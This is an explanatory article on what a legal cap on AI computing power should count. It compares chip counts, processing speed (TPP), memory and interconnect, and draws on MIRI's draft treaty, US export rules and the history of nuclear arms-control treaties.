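# What a cap on AI computing power should count: chips, processing speed, memory and interconnect

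## What is a compute cap, and what does a chip contribute to it?

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much artificial intelligence (AI) computing hardware or capacity a party may hold, buy or run, either at all or without a licence or monitoring. "Compute" means computing power. Most of it comes from AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors suited to the large matrix calculations inside modern AI models. The simplest cap would limit the number of chips. But chips differ a great deal in how fast they calculate, how much data they hold and how quickly they exchange it, so whoever drafts a cap has to decide which of these to count.

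Regulators focus on hardware because chips are physical objects that a state can count, inspect or withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. It also says that inspectors could measure compute by operations per second, by memory or by the connections between devices.

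Export rules that limit which chips a firm may sell abroad are already in force, but international agreements to cap compute have only been proposed. One of the more detailed proposals is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts large-scale AI training and tracks the chips it requires. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist, and they call many of its numbers their best guess. The draft is relevant to what a cap should count because it includes processing speed, memory and the links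 between chips in a single definition.

### The four parts of an AI chip

The draft measures capacity in units of one chip, the H100, which the American company NVIDIA announced in 2022. In its most common data-centre version, the SXM module, the H100 has 528 Tensor Cores, which are circuits that multiply and add blocks of numbers. According to *peak FLOPS*, a page of technical notes, each core performs 1,024 floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying the three figures gives 989 trillion operations per second, or 989 TFLOP/s, for 16-bit numbers.

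NVIDIA's product page lists twice that speed, 1,979 TFLOP/s, for the same 16-bit work. The higher figure assumes "sparsity", which lets the chip skip zeros that fall in a regular pattern but doesn't increase the arithmetic it actually does. Shortening the numbers to 8 bits also doubles the H100's speed, to 1,979 TFLOP/s without sparsity and 3,958 with it. A cap written in FLOP/s is therefore ambiguous by a factor of four on this chip unless it specifies the number format and whether sparsity counts.

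Five stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to the processor and hold 80 gigabytes (GB) in total. This capacity determines how much of a model fits on the chip. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, so it needs at least two H100s to run from this memory.

The path between memory and arithmetic units carries 3.35 terabytes per second. That is very fast, and still slow beside the arithmetic. Dividing 989 trillion operations by 3.35 trillion bytes shows that a program must perform about 295 operations on every byte it fetches, or the Tensor Cores stand idle for part of the time. Engineers express this as the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives in this form:

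attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Finally, the interconnect is the set of links that carry data to other chips. NVIDIA's own link, NVLink, connects the H100s within a server at 900 GB per second, counting both directions, and a general-purpose connection called PCIe carries 128 GB per second. Beyond the server, data travels over an ordinary or specialised network. The time each route needs to move the H100's full 80 GB one way illustrates how much their speeds differ.

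| Route | One-way rate | Time to move 80 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's own memory to processor | 3,350 GB/s | 0.024 seconds |
| NVLink to another chip | 450 GB/s | 0.18 seconds |
| PCIe | 64 GB/s | 1.25 seconds |
| Network link of 25 gigabits per second | about 3.1 GB/s | 26 seconds |

Links also have latency, a delay before the first data arrives, whatever their bandwidth. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits of AI hardware, models a chip using almost the same four properties: arithmetic capability, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the delay in synchronising with other chips.

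### What training and inference demand

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A program runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the errors, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the process many times. Because each batch contains many examples, each parameter fetched from memory is used in many calculations, and the Tensor Cores are usually the most heavily loaded part. The links between chips are the next most heavily loaded, because frontier models need thousands of chips, which must keep combining their adjustments so that they all work with the same model. Builders of training supercomputers have therefore cared more about the interconnect's bandwidth than its delay, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026).

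Inference runs the finished model, and for a language model it has two phases. The chip first reads the user's prompt all at once, which again keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it must fetch the model's parameters from memory again and do only a little arithmetic with them. According to *FengHuang* (2025), Qwen3, a Chinese language model, moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation when writing as when reading. In a simulation in *MLSYSIM* (2026) of a small model serving one user from one chip, 10% more memory bandwidth cut the wait per token by 8.8%, while 10% more arithmetic speed did not reduce it. When a chip serves many users together, they can share each fetch of the parameters, but the chip must still read a separate store of context for every conversation. Memory capacity also matters,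 because some frontier models need several chips just to fit, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026). Splitting a model across chips also strains the interconnect, but in inference the messages are often small and delay matters more than bandwidth.

So a chip with low arithmetic speed may still run a finished model quite well if it has enough fast memory.

### Five limits that go by the same name

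People use "compute cap" for several different things, and much confusion comes from treating them as interchangeable.

One kind of compute cap limits the performance of a single chip. US export controls have used this kind to keep the best hardware from particular buyers. They have measured performance with total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A per-chip limit alone does not stop a buyer from making up the difference with more permitted chips.

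A ceiling on total stock would limit how much computing power a country or company could own. The 1991 START treaty set a similar ceiling for nuclear weapons, allowing the United States and the Soviet Union to each deploy no more than 6,000 warheads on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. For AI, the aim would be to prevent "breakout", in which a party abandons the agreement and trains a dangerous system before anyone can stop it. The article on existing chips in MIRI's draft sets no such ceiling. A party could keep any number of chips as long as they were in declared and monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this leaves breakout times too short, and rely on verification and the threat of enforcement to compensate.

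A production cap instead limits the flow of new chips. The draft would allow its governing council to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that nobody builds up a stockpile. The limit would leave room for replacing ageing chips and for modest growth. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found production caps in only two.

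A limit on the size of unmonitored clusters restricts how much hardware anyone may run together without inspectors watching, but not how much they may own. Anyone who wants to run a larger cluster has to let inspectors monitor it.

The last kind sets a maximum number of operations for training one model. It is easy to confuse with a hardware limit because the units look alike. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures how many are performed each second. The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so they use the number of operations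 as a proxy.

Proposals disagree widely about where to set these thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten collected thresholds from MIRI's draft and three other plans, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Training run banned above | Training run licensed or monitored above | Processing speed banned above | Processing speed licensed or monitored above |
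|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

At the H100's 16-bit speed, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is about 100 chips and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is about 1,000. Oversight of hardware would begin at 16 H100s under the strictest of these plans and at about 1,000 under the loosest.

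### MIRI's "covered chip cluster"

The draft uses the term "covered chip cluster" for a set of chips that must be monitored. A set qualifies if it has either more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues included the memory test to hinder illicit training spread over many small clusters.

The two tests can give different results. NVIDIA's H100 NVL, another version of the H100, has more memory (94 GB) but somewhat slower arithmetic. Fourteen of these chips have 1,316 GB in total, which exceeds the memory threshold, but their combined speed is below 12 H100-equivalents.

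A definition of this kind also has to settle when separate chips belong to the same set. Under the draft they do so if any of these conditions holds:

- they are physically in the same place;
- the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second;
- their operator has networked them to perform workloads together.

Two standard servers with eight H100s each have a total of 16 chips and 1,280 GB of memory, which reaches the limit but does not exceed it. Adding a third server in the same building creates a covered cluster. If the third server were across town, the three would still count as one cluster if a fast enough line joined the sites, or if they worked on a shared job over a slower one.

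The draft correctly gives 15,824 as the value of two quantities that are easy to confuse: the TPP of a single H100 (989 TFLOP/s × 16 bits) and the combined speed of sixteen H100s in TFLOP/s (989 × 16 chips).

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would have to move its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and interconnects. Smaller sets of chips could stay where they are, as long as nobody combined them, rotated them between sites to avoid monitoring or used them for banned training. The choice of 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the threshold, and the 25-gigabit figure is faster than internet connections outside data centres. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Scher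 and colleagues acknowledge that the number might have to be lower, perhaps eight.

### How a limit on speed backs up a limit on operations

A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP is hard to enforce alone, since operations leave no visible trace and an inspector cannot add up what happened in a room that nobody declared. Chips are easier to find. If the hardware outside monitoring is slow enough, a banned run becomes impractically long, and this is the reason for pairing the two limits. The calculation is short:

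time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real program achieves. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then perform 16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring would begin, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban would begin. With 16-bit numbers and the same utilisation, both times double. Using 8-bit numbers would not reduce the total counted against the ceiling, because the draft counts every 8-bit operation in full.

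The protection is weaker for existing models. The draft sets a separate, lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate the treaty, many of which anyone can download. The same sixteen chips would reach that ceiling in 73 days. Having to wait two years would deter someone building a model from scratch in secret, but ten weeks probably wouldn't do much to deter someone modifying an existing one.

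Better training methods would also weaken the protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes sixteen H100s two years to train would take them eight months with the methods available a year later. To keep the training time at two years, the cluster limit would have to drop to about five H100-equivalents. This is the main reason the draft restricts research into AI algorithms as well as hardware.

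## What goes wrong when a cap counts only the number of chips?

A unit-based limit caps how many chips a party may have, regardless of what each chip can do. Most of its advantages concern inspection. An inspector can count chips without running software on them or seeing the models or data they hold, and two inspectors checking the same hall should get the same count. With a limit in FLOP/s, the parties must first agree on number formats and sparsity.

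Experience with nuclear arms control suggests that these advantages matter to negotiators. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that states negotiating inspections were under pressure to protect state and commercial secrets, limit disruption and hold down costs. The on-site inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted mostly involved simple measurement. Baker also notes that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed a weaker one, which is a reason not to dismiss a crude first step.

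Any better measure of total capacity also needs a count, because nobody can add up the speeds of chips without knowing how many there are. The problems come from using the count alone.

### A fixed number allows more each year

NVIDIA calls its AI chips GPUs (graphics processing units). In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told customers to expect new products once a year, according to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. The table below shows what a cap of 10,000 GPUs would have allowed with each of the main data-centre models since 2020. The TPP figures exclude sparsity.

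| GPU | First shipped | TPP | Memory | 10,000 GPUs, in H100-equivalents | Memory of 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 80 GB | 3,155 | 800 TB |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 10,000 | 800 TB |
| H200 | 2024 | 15,824 | 141 GB | 10,000 | 1,410 TB |
| B200 | 2024 | 40,000 | 192 GB | 25,300 | 1,920 TB |
| B300 | 2025 | 60,000 | 288 GB | 37,900 | 2,880 TB |
| Rubin | 2026 | 140,000 | 288 GB | 88,500 | 2,880 TB |

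The Rubin figure follows from the 17.5 petaflops (17,500 TFLOP/s) that NVIDIA lists for 8-bit numbers. The B200 and B300 figures are for the versions in NVIDIA's large racks, and both are calculated from ratios. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) gives Rubin's 4-bit training speed as 35 petaflops, 3.5 times its predecessor's, so the B200's is 10 petaflops. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) puts the B300 about 50% above that.

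Over six years, the computing power of 10,000 units rose from about 3,200 H100-equivalents to 88,500, a factor of 28. Some of that growth comes from shorter number formats, which newer chips process faster. With 16-bit numbers throughout, the factor is 13. Memory grew by a factor of only 3.6. On any of these measures, a cap negotiated around the A100 would be far looser today, even if everyone had complied with it.

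NVIDIA expects Rubin to train a 10-trillion-parameter model in one month with a quarter as many GPUs as the B200 generation needs. This fourfold difference is close to the ratio of the two TPP figures, although it is the company's own forecast for a workload it chose.

The unit matters even for small clusters. MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which is fewer than two Rubin GPUs. A limit of 16 chips would instead allow sixteen Rubins, which at 50% utilisation could perform 10²⁴ operations in 83 days, compared with two years for sixteen H100s. The Rubins could reach the treaty's lower ceiling for further training of existing models, 10²³ operations, in just over eight days.

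A regulator could lower the cap with each new generation of chips. Holding capacity at 10,000 H100-equivalents would require a cap of about 31,700 A100s, 2,640 B300s or 1,130 Rubins. The regulator would then be limiting processing speed, expressed as a number of chips. Each revision would also need a new agreement, and the parties who had just bought the newest chips would have the least reason to sign.

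Counting only chips is also unfair. Under a cap of 10,000 chips, someone with A100s would reach the limit with less than a twenty-eighth of the capacity of someone with 10,000 Rubins. A treaty that gave two countries the same number of chips would therefore favour whichever could buy or build better ones.

### A die, a package, a wafer or a rack

Even a regulator who ignores performance has to define one chip. A factory prints circuits on a round wafer of silicon and cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. The printing machines can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time, which limits the size of an ordinary die. NVIDIA gets around this limit by mounting two dies in one package, next to their memory, with a link between them fast enough for software to treat the pair as one GPU. The H100 has one die, while the B200, B300 and Rubin in the table each have two.

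Cerebras, another American company, makes each WSE-3 processor from a whole wafer. A cap on the number of chips would count it as one, the same as an H100. The WSE-3 has an area of 46,225 square millimetres, about 57 times that of the H100's die. Cerebras advertises a peak speed of 125 petaflops, more than a hundred times the H100's 16-bit speed, though the two figures may not treat sparsity in the same way. The WSE-3 holds 44 GB of memory on the silicon, about half as much as an H100 has beside its die.

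NVIDIA sells whole racks, such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, as single computers. The number of chips in that rack depends on what counts as a chip.

| What the inspector counts | Number in one rack |
|---|---|
| Racks | 1 |
| "Superchips" (two GPUs and one ordinary processor on a board) | 36 |
| GPU packages | 72 |
| GPU compute dies | 144 |
| NVIDIA chips of all kinds, plus memory stacks | 1,296 |

The last figure is on NVIDIA's own specification sheet. Whichever row the inspector picks, the rack has the same processing speed, about 637 H100-equivalents.

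Defining "one chip" may not settle the problem, because NVIDIA itself changed how it counts GPUs twice in ten months. The "72" in the name of its earlier Blackwell racks was the number of packages. In the March 2025 keynote, Huang said that calling a two-die Blackwell chip one GPU had been a mistake, and that from Rubin onwards each die would count as a GPU. In January 2026 the company went back to counting packages. An NVIDIA director told reporters at the briefing that CRN Asia covered that this was for consistency with Blackwell. The names of two planned racks changed accordingly.

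| Contents of the rack | Name in March 2025 | Name in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 Rubin packages (144 dies) | NVL144 | NVL72 |
| 144 Rubin Ultra packages (576 dies) | NVL576 | NVL144 |

heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains the older name of the larger rack, and Tom's Hardware uses the newer one. "NVL144" therefore moved from one machine to another with at least four times the performance. The name NVL576 also came back into use, for a system that spans several racks, according to SemiAnalysis (2026). A customs officer who relied on product names would have gone badly wrong.

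The choice of unit also affects market statistics. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) reports Huang's statement that the four largest American cloud companies bought 1.3 million Hopper-generation GPUs (the H100 and its relatives) in 2024 and 1.8 million Blackwell packages, containing 3.6 million dies, in early 2025. Purchases rose by 38% counted in packages and by 177% counted in dies. Measured by TPP, they rose by about 250%, if every Hopper chip is assigned the H100's speed and every Blackwell the B200's.

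Counting dies would not solve this problem. AMD builds its MI300X from eight small compute dies in one package, and Patel and colleagues joked that AMD could therefore advertise its eight-package server as having 64 GPUs. By AMD's own figures, an MI300X is only about 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, yet a cap on dies would count it as eight chips instead of one.

### Packing more into each unit

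Once a cap defines what counts as a chip, designers have a reason to fit more computing power into each counted unit. If the cap counts packages, a buyer near the limit will want more dies in each package. If it counts dies, the buyer will want larger dies, up to a whole wafer. If it counts racks, the buyer will want denser racks.

Chip makers were moving in this direction anyway. Rubin's 28-fold speed advantage over the A100 comes from using dies that are 14 times as fast and putting two in each package. Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, doubles the number of dies again. The Decoder describes a package with four compute dies, a terabyte of memory and a 4-bit speed of 100 petaflops, compared with Rubin's headline figure of 50. Replacing 10,000 Rubins with 10,000 Rubin Ultras would double the arithmetic speed and provide about 3.6 times the memory without changing the number of chips.

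Physics and cost limit to some extent how densely packages can be built. Patel and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra to need a base larger than the industry's current package-size standard allows. They also estimated that even an ordinary Rubin would use about 1,800 watts, all of which leaves the package as heat. But engineers already have commercial reasons to overcome these obstacles, and a unit cap would add a legal one. Buyers would have the most reason to pay extra for dense packages where the cap was tightest.

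### Washington's draft export tiers

US officials came close to proposing a system of this kind in early 2026. A draft Commerce Department rule sorted foreign buyers by the number of chips they wanted, according to *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report published in The Indian Express.

| Size of installation | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possibly a licence, with an exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software to stop them from being linked to others |
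| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits by US export-control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

Reuters wrote only of "chips", while Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* specified the GB300, the version of the B300 that goes into NVIDIA's racks. The chip model makes a large difference, since 200,000 GB300 GPUs equal about 758,000 H100s by TPP. Even "GB300" is ambiguous, because NVIDIA also uses the name for the two-GPU boards in those racks.

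Tom's Hardware compared the tiers with the rule that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025, under which a buyer in a middle group of countries could import 1,700 H100s or the equivalent without a licence. The new draft's lowest threshold, 1,000, looks stricter. In fact 1,000 GB300s have as much processing speed as 3,800 H100s, more than twice the older allowance. (The draft was stricter in another way, since it would have applied to close allies too.)

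Another article, Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, gives the unit as the GB300 "or equivalent hardware". That wording would fix much of the problem, but only if the rule also said how to measure equivalence. A thousand GB300s are equivalent to 429 Rubins by TPP but to 1,000 by memory, because both chips have 288 GB. Neither article gives a conversion rule.

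The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, as Karen Freifeld reported for Reuters, and an official described all earlier discussions as preliminary. The rule the department issued that November avoids the problem. It requires a licence when a data centre provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from China and certain other countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s or 85 Rubins, and because it is set in TPP, it doesn't need amending when the next generation of chips arrives.

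### Counting national stocks

Analysts also use unit counts to compare countries. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million. (A later heading gives China 4.8 million, but the items under it add up to about 4.6 million.) The paper warns that the gap in computing power is wider than this threefold gap in chip numbers, because the American chips are better.

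About 1.9 million of China's chips were to be H20s and B20s, which NVIDIA designed to satisfy export limits, and another 1.9 million were to come from Huawei. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. If all the NVIDIA chips were H20s, they would match about 285,000 H100s in processing speed. The American total also adds Google's and Amazon's in-house processors to NVIDIA's as though they were equivalent. CSIS leaves out smuggled chips and Chinese firms' use of foreign cloud services, so its Chinese figure understates access.

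Counting operations per second instead of chips helps only if both sides of the comparison measure them the same way. CSIS credits the leading American AI laboratories with 2.21 million H100s at 4 petaflops each, or 8,840 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). That is about 30 times the Chinese target of 300 exaflops for a national computing network, which CSIS uses as the comparison. But 4 petaflops is the H100's speed with 8-bit numbers and sparsity. If the H100s are counted at their 16-bit speed without sparsity, the ratio falls to about seven. CSIS doesn't say which number format the Chinese target assumes.

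CSIS also argues that training a frontier model depends on whether a country can gather enough chips in one place, so national totals are the wrong measure, whatever the unit. It judged that China could already assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips. If that is right, a cap on total stock could fail to limit the most worrying use of the chips, even with a perfect conversion rate.

### What happened when treaties counted missile launchers

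Arms control seems to offer a well-known example of the same mistake. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Article I barred both countries from starting to build more fixed launchers, mainly underground silos, for land-based intercontinental missiles. That froze the numbers at 1,054 American and about 1,618 Soviet launchers. A protocol set ceilings for launchers on submarines. Article IV allowed both countries to modernise and replace their missiles, and the agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry.

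By then engineers had learned to fit one missile with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The American Minuteman III carried three. By the mid-1970s it occupied 550 of the 1,054 silos, so the silos held 2,154 warheads instead of 1,054. The Soviet Union followed with the SS-18, which could carry ten. Its 308 launchers for this missile had room for 3,080 warheads.

The launcher limit did not cause this build-up. The United States had begun to deploy the Minuteman III in 1970, two years before the agreement, and its lead in multiple warheads was one reason it could accept fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. But the episode does show that limiting launchers did nothing to stop the two sides from putting more warheads on each one, which both already wanted to do. Similarly, no cap prompted NVIDIA to put two or four dies in a package.

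Negotiators chose to count launchers largely because they could verify the number. Satellites could photograph a silo but not what was under a missile's nose cone. Baker writes that the two countries relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to verify the earlier agreement, and accepted declarations and on-site inspections only in later treaties.

Later nuclear arms treaties came closer to limiting what mattered, the number of warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, set a separate ceiling for missiles with multiple warheads and restricted how many each type could carry. START, signed in 1991, assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, such as three for the Minuteman III and ten for the SS-18. Each side multiplied that number by its deployed missiles of that type, added up the results, and compared the total with the treaty's ceiling of 6,000. Aggregate TPP uses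 the same arithmetic, with an official value for each chip model in place of the assigned number of warheads.

START also capped throw-weight, roughly the weight a missile can send towards its targets, including the warheads and the stage that releases them. Each side's deployed missiles could have a total throw-weight of no more than 3,600 tonnes. The treaty included this second limit because a powerful missile with few warheads could be fitted with more later. In 2010, New START dropped the limit and counted the warheads actually mounted on each deployed missile.

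Moving from a count to a measure of capacity is much easier for chips than it was for missiles. A missile's warheads were hidden and could change, so START needed inspectors on site and radar to follow test flights, whereas a chip's rated speed is on the manufacturer's data sheet. But the count itself is harder to verify for chips. Counting launchers was attractive mainly because a satellite could do it. Nobody can count GPUs from orbit, so even the crudest cap on chips needs inspectors inside the building or reliable sales records.

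A developer with half as many chips can often train the same model in twice the time, but a country with half as many warheads cannot make up the difference by waiting. Chips also lack the natural unit of harm that warheads have. Missiles changed slowly enough for the SALT I agreement, which was meant to last five years, but in the four years from the H100 to Rubin, the TPP of a single GPU grew by almost as large a factor as the warhead count did from a single-warhead missile to the SS-18.

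## How is a chip's processing power measured?

US export rules and MIRI's draft treaty both measure a chip's processing power with total processing performance (TPP). The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its formula is:

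TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and matrix calculations consist mostly of these operations. Data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so multiplying MacTOPS by 2 gives the TFLOP/s figure that manufacturers publish. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, so multiplying a 4-bit parameter by a 16-bit input counts as a 16-bit operation.

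The rule also settles how to do the calculation:

- Use the speed without sparsity (skipping zeros).
- If the chip handles several number formats, work out the TPP for each and keep the highest.
- Add up all the processing units on the chip.

The last instruction avoids the problem of counting dies. AMD's MI325X, for example, has eight compute dies, and the rule gives it one score for all eight together.

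The H100 has a TPP of 15,824 (989 TFLOP/s × 16 bits). Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* rounds the MI325X's speed to 1,300 TFLOP/s, which gives a TPP of 20,800. Dividing that by the H100's TPP gives 1.31 H100-equivalents. A site with 1,000 H100s and 500 MI325Xs would have a total TPP of about 26.2 million, or 1,657 H100-equivalents.

Rounding can matter near a threshold. AMD's data sheet lists the MI325X at 1,307.4 TFLOP/s, so its unrounded TPP is about 20,918. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to export chips with a TPP below 21,000 to China, and the MI325X qualified by about 82 points.

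Much larger errors come from copying the wrong number. An official who used the 16-bit speed on NVIDIA's product page, which assumes sparsity, would calculate a TPP of 31,664 for the H100. If the official also multiplied by the formula's factor of 2, which the published speed already includes, the result would be 63,328, four times the correct value.

### Why the formula includes bit length

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so measuring only operations per second would give it two scores, and its manufacturer would want to quote the lower one under a limit. Multiplying operations per second by bit length gives 15,824 at 16 bits and 15,832 at 8 bits, a difference due only to rounding.

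Speed usually doubles when numbers are half as long because the same wires can deliver twice as many of them to the arithmetic units. Multiplying them takes only about a quarter of the work because, as in long multiplication on paper, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Designers who care most about short numbers can therefore more than double the speed, as NVIDIA did with Rubin. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, Rubin performs 4,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and 17,500 at 8 bits, more than four times as many. NVIDIA's totals for a data centre with 40,000 of these GPUs work out to the same speeds per chip.

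TPP stays constant across formats for the older chips in this table, but not for the newer ones. The MI350X figures come from an AMD brochure.

| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 6 bits | At 4 bits | H100-equivalents, using the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | – | – | 1.0 |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 20,919 | – | – | 1.3 |
| MI350X | 36,900 | 36,900 | 55,400 | 36,900 | 3.5 |
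| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 105,000 | 140,000 | 8.8 |

The MI350X has a high TPP because the chip processes 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones. If AMD removed the 6-bit mode, the chip's TPP would fall by a third, although the chip would do all its other work at the same speed. That is an odd result for a measure of capacity, and a manufacturer with a chip near a threshold would surely notice that it could lower the chip's TPP this way.

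The draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits "or" a TPP of 15,824, but the two definitions aren't interchangeable. A Rubin counts as 4.0 H100-equivalents under the first and 8.8 under the second, so the limit of 16 for unmonitored clusters would allow either three Rubins or only one. Elsewhere the draft calculates a cluster's size by adding up the TPP of its chips, which favours the stricter reading, but it omits the American instruction to use the format with the highest score.

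In 2006 the United States replaced "composite theoretical performance", the measure it had used to rate computers. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), several government departments concluded that the measure had become outdated as computer design changed. It gave similar scores to machines built from cheap, widely available processors and to specialised supercomputers that mattered more for national security.

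The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, which scientific simulations often need. Intel still publishes the values for its processors. The measure now looks badly out of date for AI. Without their Tensor Cores, the H100 performs 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second and Rubin performs 33 trillion, so four years of development brought no gain in this kind of arithmetic.

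### Training with 4-bit numbers

TPP counts one 16-bit operation as equal to four 4-bit operations. This weighting would be fair if developers needed four times as many operations when using 4-bit numbers, but recent research suggests they may need hardly any extra.

A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, which are too few on their own to train a model. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format divides numbers into small blocks and stores a scale factor with each block, so the same 16 values can represent very small numbers in one block and large ones in another. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with this format and compared it with 8-bit training. The prediction error was almost the same throughout, with a small gap late in training. Using higher precision for a small part of the training narrowed this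 gap. The 4-bit model did about as well on most tests but slightly worse at coding.

That run took about 7 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The draft treaty would ban training at 10²⁴ operations, so 4-bit training already works at close to the banned scale.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the hardware that benefits, and frontier models are much larger than those tested. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which compares methods of 4-bit training on medium-sized models, cautions that its conclusions might not hold for larger production runs or for post-training, the further training a model receives after the first stage. Still, a cap has to last for years, so it would be unwise to write one that assumes 4-bit training will stay experimental.

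A cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents would allow 10,000 H100s or 1,130 Rubins. Their combined peak speeds, in petaflops, are as follows.

| Number format | 10,000 H100s | 1,130 Rubins |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9,890 | 4,520 |
| 8-bit | 19,790 | 19,775 |
| 4-bit | – | 39,550 |

The H100s and the Rubins have equal processing power only at 8 bits. A developer who trained in 16 bits would get less than half as much from the Rubins as from the H100s. If the developer could train in 4 bits, the Rubins would provide twice what the H100s offer at their fastest. Using fewer bits per number also speeds up inference, at least while the chip is processing a prompt.

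### The draft treaty counts training operations differently

The draft's limits on training runs use another rule. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent of the operations or the raw total, whichever is higher. The draft doesn't define "equivalent", but if it means scaling by bit length, as TPP does, then 10²⁴ operations would count like this:

| Format used | 16-bit equivalent | Raw total | Amount that counts |
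|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 16-bit | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit | 5 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 4-bit | 2.5 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |

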